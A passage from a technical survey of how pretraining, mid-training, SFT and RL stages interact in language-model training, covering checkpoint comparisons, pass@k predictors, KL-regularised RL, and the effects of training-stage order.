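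Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) report two more pairs of checkpoints with nearly equal scores in *PriFT*, which compares ways of weighting tokens during SFT. DFT weights each token by the probability that the model currently gives it, while PriFT-prob uses the probability from a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. On Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy in mathematics was 36.4% after DFT and 36.7% after PriFT-prob. The same RL procedure then raised the DFT checkpoint to 39.6% and the PriFT-prob checkpoint to 46.2%. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, both checkpoints scored about 31.4% before RL. Afterwards, the DFT checkpoint scored 35.2% and the PriFT-prob checkpoint 38.6%.

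DFT seems to make a model overconfident. It raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, which increases their weight and so raises their probability further. This improves the average answer but makes answers less varied, and RL can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes gives. The DFT checkpoint is therefore somewhat like checkpoint A in the hypothetical example.

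### Unequal scores that converge

Before RL, Qwen3-8B-Base trained with plain SFT scored 23.2%, 13 points below the version trained with DFT. After RL, it scored 42.7%, 3 points above the DFT version. RL can therefore more than make up for a low SFT score. In other experiments, RL removed nearly all the differences in score. When Kang and colleagues gave Qwen3 models more SFT examples, the scores after SFT rose substantially, but the scores after RL stayed about the same.

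The most extreme case is in Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on worked solutions to school maths problems, after putting realistic mistakes into some or all of the solutions. They tried 361 versions, varying the type of mistake, its position, the share of bad solutions and whether the final answer was also wrong. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. On this measure, accuracy after SFT was 43.6% with clean data and averaged 13.8% when all the solutions were bad. After RL on the original problems, the models scored about 60% regardless of the share of bad solutions. The worst version was 44 points below the clean one before RL and 2 points below it afterwards.

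Other starting points do not fit a score-to-score mechanism in which every SFT score leads to 60%, although such a constant function would be stable. The base model solved 22% of problems in single attempts before any SFT, and RL without SFT raised this only to 35%. SFT on just eight three-line examples, each with a wrong sum in the right layout, led to 69% after RL. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches the form of an answer here, while RL finds the reasoning. The grader accepted only answers in an exact format, so a model that had not learned the format would often have earned no reward even for correct reasoning. Models that converge on the same score can also have different weights, so two models at 60% could respond differently to a further stage.

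### How far a better summary helps

Pass@k may be a better summary because it measures how often RL will have a right answer to reinforce, but the evidence is mixed. Kang and colleagues found that the score after RL had a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.78 with the ordinary SFT score and 0.92 to 0.98 with pass@64. In the experiments of Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, plain SFT on Qwen3-8B-Base had a lower pass@16 than DFT (55.0% against 57.4%) but did better after RL. Misra and colleagues found correlations close to zero for every k up to 32.

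That last result conflicts less with Kang's than it seems. The final scores of the 361 models were so close together that a predictor had hardly any variation to explain. Kang and colleagues calculated correlations only for Llama and Mistral models, and left out Qwen3, whose final scores were also close together.

Pass@k may not be enough even when there is variation to explain. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to half of their SFT checkpoints and used it to predict the results of the other half. When the checkpoints came from different selections of SFT data, pass@64 explained 92% of the variation for Llama and 98% for Mistral. When they differed in the number of examples and passes over them, pass@64 explained 87% for Llama but only 57% for Mistral, where the loss on held-out SFT examples explained 79%. However, the held-out loss can't be used to compare SFT datasets, because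 each dataset has its own held-out examples.

These fits are usable in the way total cholesterol is usable when the diets being compared are few and similar. A lab that has run RL on a few of its SFT checkpoints can reasonably use a line fitted to the results to choose among other checkpoints made in similar ways. It would need a new line for a new base model or a new kind of SFT, and for Qwen3 the line might be flat.

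## How earlier training changes what reinforcement learning does

In the hypothetical example of KL-regularised RL, good answers earned a reward of 1, bad ones earned 0, and β was 0.5. If β is 0.2 instead, the closed-form solution multiplies the odds of a good answer by exp(5), or about 148, whatever the model learned before. The table applies this to four models that differ only in how often they gave a good answer to one problem before RL. Pass@128 is the chance that at least one of 128 answers is good.

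| Good answers before RL | Good answers after RL | pass@128 before | pass@128 after | Chance of a good answer in six samples before RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 72% | 100% | 5.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.015 | 1.3% | 85% | 0.06% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As before, RL raises the log-odds by the same amount in each of the first three rows (exactly 5), but it raises the probability by 0.84, 0.59 and 0.015 respectively.

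The last column matters because real RL has to learn from a few sampled answers per prompt. With six samples for each of 1,024 prompts, a model that starts with a success rate of 0.01 will have at least one success on about 60 prompts. A model that starts at 0.0001 will average fewer than one such prompt per batch, so it will learn nothing from most of its updates. Training may well end before it improves. In that case, RL has almost no effect on one model and a large effect on the other. Rescaling the scores can't remove this interaction, because it keeps equal scores equal and unequal scores unequal.

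### Setting the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed the starting probability directly. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce a film quotation some of the time and another to avoid it, and left a third unchanged. They then ran RL with a reward for answers that contained the exact quotation. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained it.

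| Model | Unmodified, before RL | Unmodified, after RL | Trained to produce it, before RL | Trained to produce it, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |

The copies trained to avoid the quotation stayed at zero. For Qwen3-1.7B, RL multiplied the odds of producing the quotation by about 23 in the unmodified copy and by about 465 in the copy trained to produce it. The exact formula would give the same factor for both, so here the interaction between earlier training and RL remains even in log-odds. This is expected if the unmodified copy rarely succeeded during RL.

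The starting probability matters less if the reward gives partial credit. When Clay and colleagues scored answers by how few edits would turn them into the quotation, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition maths problem, which it solved in 4% of attempts. Training that rewarded only the right answer raised this to 10%, and training that also gave credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92%. Listing those steps requires already having the solution, so the method is hardly practical, but it shows that the interaction between earlier training and reinforcement learning depends on the reward function. However, a copy trained to avoid the right answer learned to earn partial credit but still never solved the problem.

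A model may also know all the parts of a solution without being able to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding 3 to the first digit. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any of 150 test problems that required both, even with 64 attempts at each. RL then did nothing for two of the models, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48%. Before RL, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for RL to work, even though the model had solved none of the test problems beforehand.

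After Qwen3-1.7B had been trained on both operations and fine-tuned on 100 examples combining them, RL raised its score from 6% to 45%. A copy trained on only the first operation stayed at zero after the same fine-tuning and RL. With 300 combined examples, RL raised the score of the copy trained on both operations from 75% to 99%. This gain was smaller than the gain with 100 examples in percentage points (24 versus 39) but larger in log-odds (3.3 versus 2.5), so whether the additional examples made RL more or less effective depends on which of these scales is used.

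### Pretraining on synthetic problems

Clay's and Qu's models had been pretrained on data that the experimenters did not choose. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue avoided this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining their own models on synthetic word problems. Each problem starts as a graph of quantities linked by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The number of operations sets the difficulty, and a template turns the graph into a story about a subject such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools. A solution counts as correct only if every step and the final answer are right, which rules out lucky guesses.

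The models had 100 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The RL stage used GRPO with six answers per problem. Like Instella's RL, GRPO weights each answer against its group's average. Each run used about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems with 2–10 operations, regardless of which range of problems it trained on. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts. On harder problems, the choice of training range mattered. RL on problems with 11–14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on that range and on problems with 15–20 operations. The reward hardly rose in runs on 17–20 operations, and it soon levelled off in runs on 7–10, presumably because the model had little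 left to learn there.

The KL penalty cannot explain the failure on the hardest range. Zhang and colleagues set its weight to 0.001, so with a reward gap of 1 the closed-form solution would multiply the odds of a right answer by exp(1000). That would make a right answer nearly certain from practically any starting probability above zero. The sampling and the optimisation must have limited the model.

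The next experiment kept the RL stage fixed and varied the pretraining data. Most of the pretraining problems had 2 to 20 operations and were set in one kind of story, context A. The rest had only two operations and were set in a second kind, context B, which made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the problems. RL then used problems with 2 to 20 operations, half from each context. Even after this training, models pretrained with 0% or 0.1% context B could not solve the harder problems in that context. Models pretrained with 1% or more could, even at 20 operations, and their pass@128 was up to 60 points higher.

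The range of problems in the pretraining data matters as well as their share. In another experiment, context B again made up 0.1% of pretraining, but this time its problems covered the whole range from 2 to 20 operations. RL then improved performance in context B substantially, even when all the RL problems came from context A.

Extra pretraining data can make RL more useful up to a point, beyond which the model learns in pretraining some of what RL would otherwise have taught it. When the experimenters raised the share of the hardest problems in pretraining, both the base models and the final models improved. But RL's own contribution on problems with 15–20 operations was largest when the share was 20%, at more than 22 points of pass@128, and was smaller at larger shares.

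The 10.8% advantage of mid-training plus RL over RL alone also depends on the compute budget, the difficulty of the problems and the metric. The experimenters estimate that one RL problem with six answers uses as much compute as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training. They compared five ways of dividing the budget. Using 20% for RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11–14 operations, and using 80% gave the best pass@1 on those with 15–20. But RL alone gave the best pass@128 on the harder range once the total budget reached the equivalent of 8.4 billion tokens. Perhaps mid-training mainly reduces the compute RL needs to find its first successes, which matters less when compute is plentiful.

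The experimenters wrote all the data, so they know what each model had seen, and the models differed only in the random seed and the factors being tested. This is good evidence that the effect of an unchanged RL stage can depend on pretraining. The thresholds, however, may not apply to other models. In this experiment 0.1% of pretraining was 10 million tokens, whereas 0.1% of Instella's 7.1 trillion would be 7.1 billion, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the share or the amount matters. The experiment also had no SFT stage, and few real skills divide into countable operations. Learning when to refuse a request, for example, probably doesn't.

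### Llama and Qwen

Larger models can also respond very differently to the same RL recipe. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied one recipe to Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, using maths problems with 16 answers each and no KL penalty. Qwen improved on every test, and its correct answers gradually became longer. Llama tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it hit the 4,096-token limit. It gained little and got worse on GSM8K.

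The two models differ in their tokenisers, architectures and training, so this comparison cannot show which difference mattered. The OctoThinker team therefore changed Llama's training by adding 20 billion tokens of mid-training on mathematical web pages before RL. One collection, MegaMath-Web-Pro, made RL much more effective. Another, FineMath-4plus, helped only marginally, and the model trained on it still answered first and then repeated itself. Before RL, the two mid-trained models had differed only slightly.

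Adding long worked solutions to the mid-training data further improved the results of RL but made it unstable, with sudden drops in performance. The team responded by rewriting the RL prompt and raising the length limit in steps. These fixes were sensible, but they mean that some later comparisons changed the RL stage as well as mid-training.

In a longer run, Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied RL to checkpoints saved after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The last two had similar scores before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterwards. The learning rate was still falling between these two checkpoints, so the amount of data was not the only difference.

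The final models were trained on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion with the rate falling. Before RL, the version trained on long worked solutions scored 25.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while the original Llama scored 7.4%. After RL, it performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B, but some of its final advantage over the original Llama must come from its higher starting score.

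### A head start or a larger gain

To find the interaction, we have to subtract the head start. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, provide enough numbers to do this. They mid-trained seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on about 27 billion tokens each, and ran RL on several of them both with and without mid-training. They conclude that mid-training is essential for RL. For Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, their averages give the following, in percentage points:

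| Subject | Effect of mid-training without RL | Effect of mid-training with RL | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 39.8 | about 37 | about −3 |
| Code | 8.5 | about 14 | about +5 |
| Science | 6.6 | about 5 | about −2 |

Code was the only area where RL added clearly more to the mid-trained model than to the base model. In maths and science, nearly all of the final gap between the two models existed before RL began. The maths average combines two opposite patterns. On the AIME competition problems, the base model stayed near zero throughout RL, while the mid-trained model improved by a few points. On MATH500, the base model had much more room to improve because it started at 26%, compared with 81% for the mid-trained model.

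On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, RL lowered the scores of the base Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B models but raised those of the mid-trained versions by 18 and 19 points. This looks like a stronger interaction between mid-training and RL, because measuring the scores on a different scale would not give the two effects the same sign. However, the drop in the base models' scores may not mean much, since they were 20% and 27% before RL and guessing among four options gives 25%.

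The choice of RL prompts probably put the base models at a disadvantage. Runwal and colleagues selected maths prompts that the mid-trained Granite model had solved exactly once in 16 attempts. Many of these would be too hard for a base model, and RL on overly hard problems achieved very little in Zhang's experiments. A developer with only a base model would choose easier prompts, and RL might then help more than it did in these runs.

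A cleaner comparison is between models mid-trained on maths and code and models mid-trained on maths, code and science. Both groups then went through RL on maths and code. The table shows how many points RL added to their GPQA-Diamond scores.

| Model | RL's gain without science in mid-training | RL's gain with science in mid-training | Contrast | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5 | 13.0 | 9.4 | 0.45 |
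| Granite-3.3-8B | 16.5 | 23.7 | 7.2 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.1 | 16.8 | 3.7 | 0.01 |

The contrast is positive for all three models, although for Mistral it is close to zero in log-odds. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each RL run, and GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the smaller contrasts could be due to chance. Adding science to the RL data made much less difference than adding it to mid-training, changing the GPQA-Diamond score by about 2 points at most, whichever mid-training the model had.

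Runwal's team also compared the weights before and after RL. In Granite, with or without mid-training, RL changed about 4% of the weights by more than 1%, and the total change was about the same size. They describe the weight changes as identical, but changes of equal size can have different directions. This happened in their mid-training experiments, where the mixes with and without science moved Granite's weights almost equally far, but the cosine similarity between the two changes was only 0.52 (1 would mean the same direction). RL may therefore affect Granite quite differently depending on whether it had mid-training.

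Earlier training sometimes gives a model a head start without visibly changing how much it gains from RL. In one test from *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mid-trained model began RL about two points ahead of its counterpart on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs to fix, and was still about two points ahead after 20 steps. As the paper notes, 20 steps are too few to measure what RL can add.

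*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of improving a 1-billion-parameter base model pretrained on 50 billion tokens. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in maths and reasoning made RL's gain on competition problems much larger. Making the model four times as big made it better both before and after RL, but RL's gain stayed about the same.

The experiments also included RL on checkpoints from early in pretraining. For a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, RL raised the GSM8K score from about 2% to about 18%, excluding runs with other seeds in which RL failed to improve the model. Such failures are expected when successes are rare, since a run's progress then depends on whether it happens to sample some.

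SFT depends on mid-training in a similar way. In the mid-training study by Liu and colleagues, a maths mix lowered the loss on school maths problems after SFT from 0.942 to 0.851 but made no difference to Python code. The code mix, which had helped so much with Python, helped only slightly with maths. For the smallest model, the benefit correlated at 0.87 with how much closer the mid-training mix was to the SFT data than ordinary web text was, measured by token frequency. However, all these losses were measured after SFT, so mid-training could have lowered them before SFT began rather than increased the effect of SFT.

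### Does RL add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RL can give a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. According to Zhang and colleagues, Yang Yue and co-authors argued in 2025 that the base model limits what RL can achieve. Their RL-trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the advantage shrank with more attempts. Zhang and colleagues also cite ProRL and several other studies that reported large gains from RL on synthetic tasks that base models did badly on.

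Both results can be right if they come from models that were prepared differently for the test. Zhang's models showed the first pattern on problems with 2 to 10 operations, which pretraining had covered, and the second on longer problems. Qu makes the stronger claim that the question has no answer until we specify what the base model can already do.

The table at the start of this section suggests that pass@k cannot show whether RL has created a new ability. Multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 148 has no visible effect on pass@128 when the starting probability is 0.1, but raises it from 1% to 85% when the starting probability is 0.0001. In both cases RL has only reweighted answers that the model could already give, although the second looks like a new ability. Zhang and colleagues treat an increase in pass@128 as a true gain in capability. It is one for a user, but reweighting alone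 could produce it.

SFT and RL can also interact, so that RL's effect on pass@32 changes sign depending on whether SFT came first. When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to base checkpoints, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K, but when they applied it after SFT, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell. This suggests that some of the evidence that RL doesn't add new abilities may come from testing RL only after SFT. Pass@32 ended up about the same by either route, so these results don't show that skipping SFT gives a much better model.

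RL on one set of problems can apparently make a model likely to solve others, even ones it had no chance of solving before. The closed-form solution rules this out, but it treats every prompt separately, while a network uses the same weights for all prompts. In Zhang's experiments, RL on problems with 11–14 operations helped with problems of 15–20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

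It is hard to show that the starting probability was zero. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will fail 128 times in a row about once in 13 tries, and according to the formula, RL with β = 0.2 would raise its success rate from 2% to 75%. The choice of problems also matters, since Gemma failed every test problem but had occasionally solved some of the RL training prompts. To find out in advance whether RL has anything to reinforce, a developer should therefore sample answers to the prompts that RL will use.

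## Why the order of stages matters

Developers usually run SFT before RL. Reversing them would almost certainly produce a different model, because the first stage changes the weights that the second starts from. The size of the difference depends mainly on how far the stages move the weights. It is tiny, and there is a formula for it, when each stage is a single training step, but the order can determine the final model when each stage runs until it converges.

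### Two training steps

Let θ be the list of a model's weights and L_A(θ) its loss on dataset A. The gradient g_A lists the slopes of L_A, one for each weight. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a plain training step moves the weights the opposite way, from θ to θ − ηg_A, where η is the learning rate. The Hessian H_A is the table of second derivatives of L_A. When the weights change by a small vector v, the gradient changes by about H_A v.

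Start at θ_0, take one step on A and then one on B. The step on B uses B's gradient at the new point, which is

g_B(θ_0 − ηg_A) = g_B − ηH_B g_A + O(η²).

Every g and H on the right is the value at θ_0, and O(η²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as η² when η gets small. Putting the two steps together gives

θ_AB = θ_0 − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A + O(η³).

For the other order, swap A and B. The middle term stays the same, so it cancels when we subtract:

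θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³).

The expression in parentheses is the Lie bracket of the two updates, a concept from differential geometry. H_B g_A describes how a step on A changes the gradient that the step on B follows, and H_A g_B describes the reverse. If these two effects are equal, the bracket is zero and the order makes no difference at this level of precision. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, derived the bracket for training on one task after another and conjectured that a non-zero bracket may be linked to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

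Suppose a model has a single weight, θ. Dataset A has the loss L_A = ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1, and dataset B has the loss L_B = (θ + 1)², which is lowest at θ = −1. The gradients are θ − 1 and 2(θ + 1), and the Hessians are 1 and 2. Training starts at θ = 0 with learning rate η = 0.1.

A step on A moves the weight to 0.1. B's gradient there is 2.2, so the step on B moves it to 0.1 − 0.22 = −0.12. In the other order, the step on B moves the weight to −0.2, where A's gradient is −1.2, and the step on A brings it back to −0.08. The gap is −0.04. At the starting point g_A = −1 and g_B = 2, so the formula gives

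0.1² × (2 × (−1) − 1 × 2) = −0.04.

It is exact here because the losses are quadratic, so the Hessians are the same everywhere and the higher-order terms vanish. Halving the learning rate would cut the gap to a quarter.

### From single steps to whole stages

Each step on A multiplies the weight's distance from 1 by 0.9, and each step on B multiplies its distance from −1 by 0.8. If each stage runs for k steps, the gap between the two orders is −2(1 − 0.9^k)(1 − 0.8^k).

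| Steps on each dataset | A then B | B then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| 5 | −0.54 | 0.01 | −0.55 |
| 20 | −0.98 | 0.76 | −1.74 |
| 50 | −1.00 | 0.99 | −1.99 |
| Until convergence | −1 | 1 | −2 |

At convergence, the result depends only on the last stage. By then, the bracket is a poor estimate of the gap. If we treat five steps as one step five times as long, the formula predicts a gap of −1, almost twice the true one, and for twenty steps it predicts −16. But both stages follow the same rules in every row of the table, so the pipeline is modular however large the gap becomes.

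The last stage alone determines the final weights only if its loss has a single optimum that training reaches from any starting point. A large network usually has many sets of weights with nearly the same loss, and training tends to stop at one near where it began. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and is trained on stage A and then stage B. A's loss is lowest when both weights are 1, and B's loss is lowest when x = −1, whatever y is. If both weights start at zero, training ends at x = −1 and y = 1, so B overwrites the value of x learned from A but leaves y unchanged.

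KL-regularised RL retains some influence from its starting point even at its exact optimum, because the reference policy is a factor in the solution. Suppose that half the answers in the SFT data are right, that SFT fits these data exactly, and that RL with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of a right answer by 7.4. The final model is right 88% of the time if SFT comes first, but only 50% if RL comes first, because fitting the data exactly removes the effect of the earlier RL. Two exact RL stages on the same prompts give the same result in either order, provided that each uses its own starting checkpoint as the reference, because each multiplies the policy by its own exp(r/β).

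With long stages, the order effect and forgetting are almost the same thing. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, trained small image classifiers on pairs of tasks in both orders. The rise in the loss on task A after training on task B matched the difference in A's loss between the two orders almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong points out that this is close to true by construction. If A comes last, the network ends near A's optimum, so the difference between the orders is simply the damage that B does when it comes last. (In the one-weight example, both quantities are 2.)

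Kwapong also measured the bracket during the first 20 steps on B. When the network had learned A well, the size of the bracket predicted the ranking of the eventual order gaps fairly well, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.83. For a network that had reached only 78% accuracy, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.29. So a formula for two tiny steps can help predict the effect of order over several hundred steps, but not reliably.

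### Predicting the better order

A developer usually cares about performance on some target E more than about the weights themselves. Let g_E be the gradient of the target loss. Then

L_E(θ_AB) − L_E(θ_BA) = η²σ + O(η³), with σ = ⟨g_E, H_B g_A − H_A g_B⟩,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If σ is negative, training on A first gives the lower target loss. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, turns this into a method for choosing the order of two datasets without trying both.

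The formula is more accurate when g_E is measured at θ_0 − η(g_A + g_B), roughly where both orders end up, instead of at θ_0. In the one-weight example with A itself as the target, the target loss is 0.6272 after A then B and 0.5832 after B then A, a difference of 0.044. The formula gives 0.040 with g_E measured at θ_0 and 0.044 with g_E measured near the endpoint. Both estimates are positive, so B should go first.

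Sweeney calculated σ once, before any training, and then checked whether its sign correctly predicted the better order after 1, 20 or 50 steps on each dataset, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Training | 1 step | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, Llama-3.2-1B | 93.0% | 81.5% | 65.3% |
| SFT, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.1% | 73.1% | not tested |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.9% | 72.2% | not tested |

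A simpler rule is to train last on the dataset whose gradient is more similar to the target's. On one set of 204 choices for Llama-3.2-1B, this rule was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the bracket, so the Hessians add useful information. The bracket method also extends to more than two datasets. With three, summing the pairwise scores found the best of the six possible orders in 87.5% of trials.

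These predictions are good, but the differences they predict are small. At a learning rate of 0.001, the two orders gave Llama-3.2-1B target losses that differed by about 0.0003 on average. For the language models, Sweeney mostly trained two weight matrices in the last layer, between 1% and 2% of the parameters. Training the same kinds of matrices in eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B still gave 80.9% accuracy. But accuracy was already falling at 50 steps, and Instella's RL training alone ran for 1,400 steps. The experiments also only swapped two datasets within one kind of training, such as two sets of SFT examples, and didn't test swapping SFT with DPO or RL, which would change the objective as well as the data.

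The most serious practical limit is the optimiser. Sweeney's main results come from plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares. With AdamW, the same predictor's accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance, at 47.7% after 5 steps, 57.1% after 20 and 46.7% after 50.

### Optimisers that remember earlier gradients

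The formula fails for AdamW because it assumes that each gradient acts once. With AdamW, a gradient enters the running average and keeps moving the weights in later steps. Sweeney (2026) shows in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that this makes the order effect in a short run proportional to η instead of η².

Simple momentum is enough to make the order of training matter. The optimizer keeps a running average m of the gradients. At each step, it updates m to 0.9m + 0.1g, where g is the current gradient, and then lowers the weight by ηm. After two steps, the first gradient has a total coefficient of 0.19η and the second has 0.1η, so swapping two different gradients would change the result even if neither depended on the current weight.

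In the one-weight example, starting with m = 0, A then B now ends at −0.0012 and B then A ends at −0.0278. The gap is about +0.027, compared with −0.04 for plain steps, so momentum has reversed its sign. If we cut the learning rate to 0.01, the momentum gap falls to about 0.0027, a tenth of its former size, and the plain gap falls to −0.0004, a hundredth of its former size.

In a long stage, this particular effect comes mostly from the last few dozen steps, because a gradient from 50 steps ago has already had nearly its full effect. But the order of examples can still matter enough to make a comparison between mixtures unreliable. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 AdamW steps on two mixtures of maths and code, shuffling each mixture in 25 different ways. At the highest learning rate, the average losses of the two mixtures differed by 0.0013, but the standard deviation between shuffles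 was 0.0042. Someone comparing one run of each would have chosen the wrong mixture about 44% of the time.

Experiments that swap two stages need several runs with different shuffles to establish whether a small difference in results comes from the order. A swap that resets the optimiser's running averages between stages is also a different intervention from one that carries them over.

### The trace that order leaves in the weights

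In a simple chain of stages, order can affect later behaviour only through the weights, so if the order matters, the weights must contain some trace of it. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) looks for that trace along the direction the bracket predicts.

The test uses two copies of a model. One copy takes a single training step on A and then one on B, and the other takes the two steps in reverse order. We know A, B and the starting model, but not which copy is which. To tell them apart, we subtract one copy's weights from the other's and check whether the difference points along H_B g_A − H_A g_B or against it. Across four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the test correctly identified the order for 66 of 72 pairs of copies. A similar test that used only one copy was right 77.8% of the time for Qwen-3-4B and no better than chance for the other three models.

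The swap also affects some tokens more than others. On Qwen-3-4B, Sweeney used the bracket to pick out ten tokens that accounted for much of the difference in loss between the two orders, and reduced their weight in training by 90%. This closed a median 32% of the difference. Doing the same to similarly common tokens with scores near zero had almost no effect.

The trace soon fades. Sweeney gave both copies of Qwen-3-4B the same further training on a third dataset. In the 18 of 20 runs that started with a trace in the predicted direction, the median share that survived was 27% after four more steps, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. The one-weight model behaves similarly, since each later step on B shrinks any gap between two copies by a fifth. However, the measurement covers only the part of the difference that lies along the original bracket, so the copies may still differ in other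 ways.

None of this would let an auditor determine the order of a finished model's training stages. The copies in the main test had received only two training steps each.

### SFT and RL in either order

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct comparison of whole stages in *SRFT*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and tested it on five benchmarks. Scores are percentages.

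| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 44.8 | 64.8 | 16.5 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| SFT | 21.2 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 37.1 | 42.2 | 47.3 |
| RL | 21.2 | 59.3 | 83.6 | 36.4 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 24.5 | 59.3 | 86.4 | 39.3 | 53.1 | 52.5 |
| RL, then SFT | 10.5 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 32.0 | 30.7 | 37.4 |

The order makes a difference of 15 points. RL after SFT adds 5 points, while SFT after RL takes away 12 and leaves the model only slightly better than it was before any training.

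In the reversed pipeline, the earlier RL seems to have made SFT less effective. The pipeline scored 10 points lower than SFT alone, which scored about 47. If SFT had wiped out the effects of RL and then had its usual effect, the two scores would have been about the same.

Fu and colleagues explain this with entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. RL leaves the entropy very low, so the model nearly always gives much the same answer. When SFT then begins, the entropy rises sharply and the score drops sharply. The entropy then declines gradually and levels off after about 90 steps. In a base model, SFT raises the entropy only briefly, then lowers it steadily while the score improves. Fu and colleagues conclude that RL reduces a model's plasticity, its capacity to learn from further training.

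The explanation is plausible, but the entropy curves could reflect a symptom of the trouble rather than its cause. One could check by stopping RL from lowering the entropy so far, for instance by rewarding varied answers, and then running the same SFT stage. Fu and colleagues tried adding a KL penalty to SFT to limit how far it moved the model, and report that this raised the average only to 38.3. That number is hard to trust because their main results include a model trained with the same kind of penalised SFT but no RL, and its scores are identical on four of the five benchmarks and 0.1 points lower on the other. The two rows may well describe the same model.

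Other numbers in the paper are also inconsistent. Elsewhere it reports an average of 54.3 for SFT on the same five benchmarks and 54.5 for SFT followed by RL, which would mean RL adds almost nothing after SFT. The paper reports a result for the reversed pipeline only once, so the 15-point gap is a rough estimate.

The SFT stage was probably too weak. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, reran it with the published settings and got an average score of 48.3 on a slightly different set of benchmarks. With a learning rate ten times as high and other settings from earlier studies, the average rose to 53.8. If SFT after RL causes a dip followed by a slow recovery, a low learning rate could keep the model from recovering. Limozin and colleagues did not test the reversed order, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain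 with better settings.

A third option is to train on both signals at once. In the one-weight example, minimising the sum L_A + L_B gives θ = −⅓, a compromise that neither order reaches. Several groups had reported that mixing SFT and RL beats running them in sequence. Limozin and colleagues traced much of this apparent advantage to weak SFT baselines, some of them caused by a software bug that dropped most of the gradients in each update. After the corrections, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed method. On Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen less mathematics in pretraining, the averages were 43.7 and 21.5. RL began there with about 60% of its training reward because SFT had come first, while the mixed methods began near zero.

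Running SFT before RL does not always help. In *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) found that SFT followed by RL did not consistently beat RL alone, and that the head start from SFT shrank as RL went on. Adding the two objectives together did worst of all in their preliminary test. Combining them selectively, with a small add-on network that learns which SFT updates help raise the reward, did better than SFT followed by RL on all three of their models.

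The learning rate is another reason to expect an asymmetry. Instella's SFT stage had a peak learning rate 100 times that of its RL stage. If a developer swaps two such stages without changing their learning rates, the stage with the much larger steps comes last, where it is most likely to overwrite the other's changes.

### Two theorems on SFT and RL

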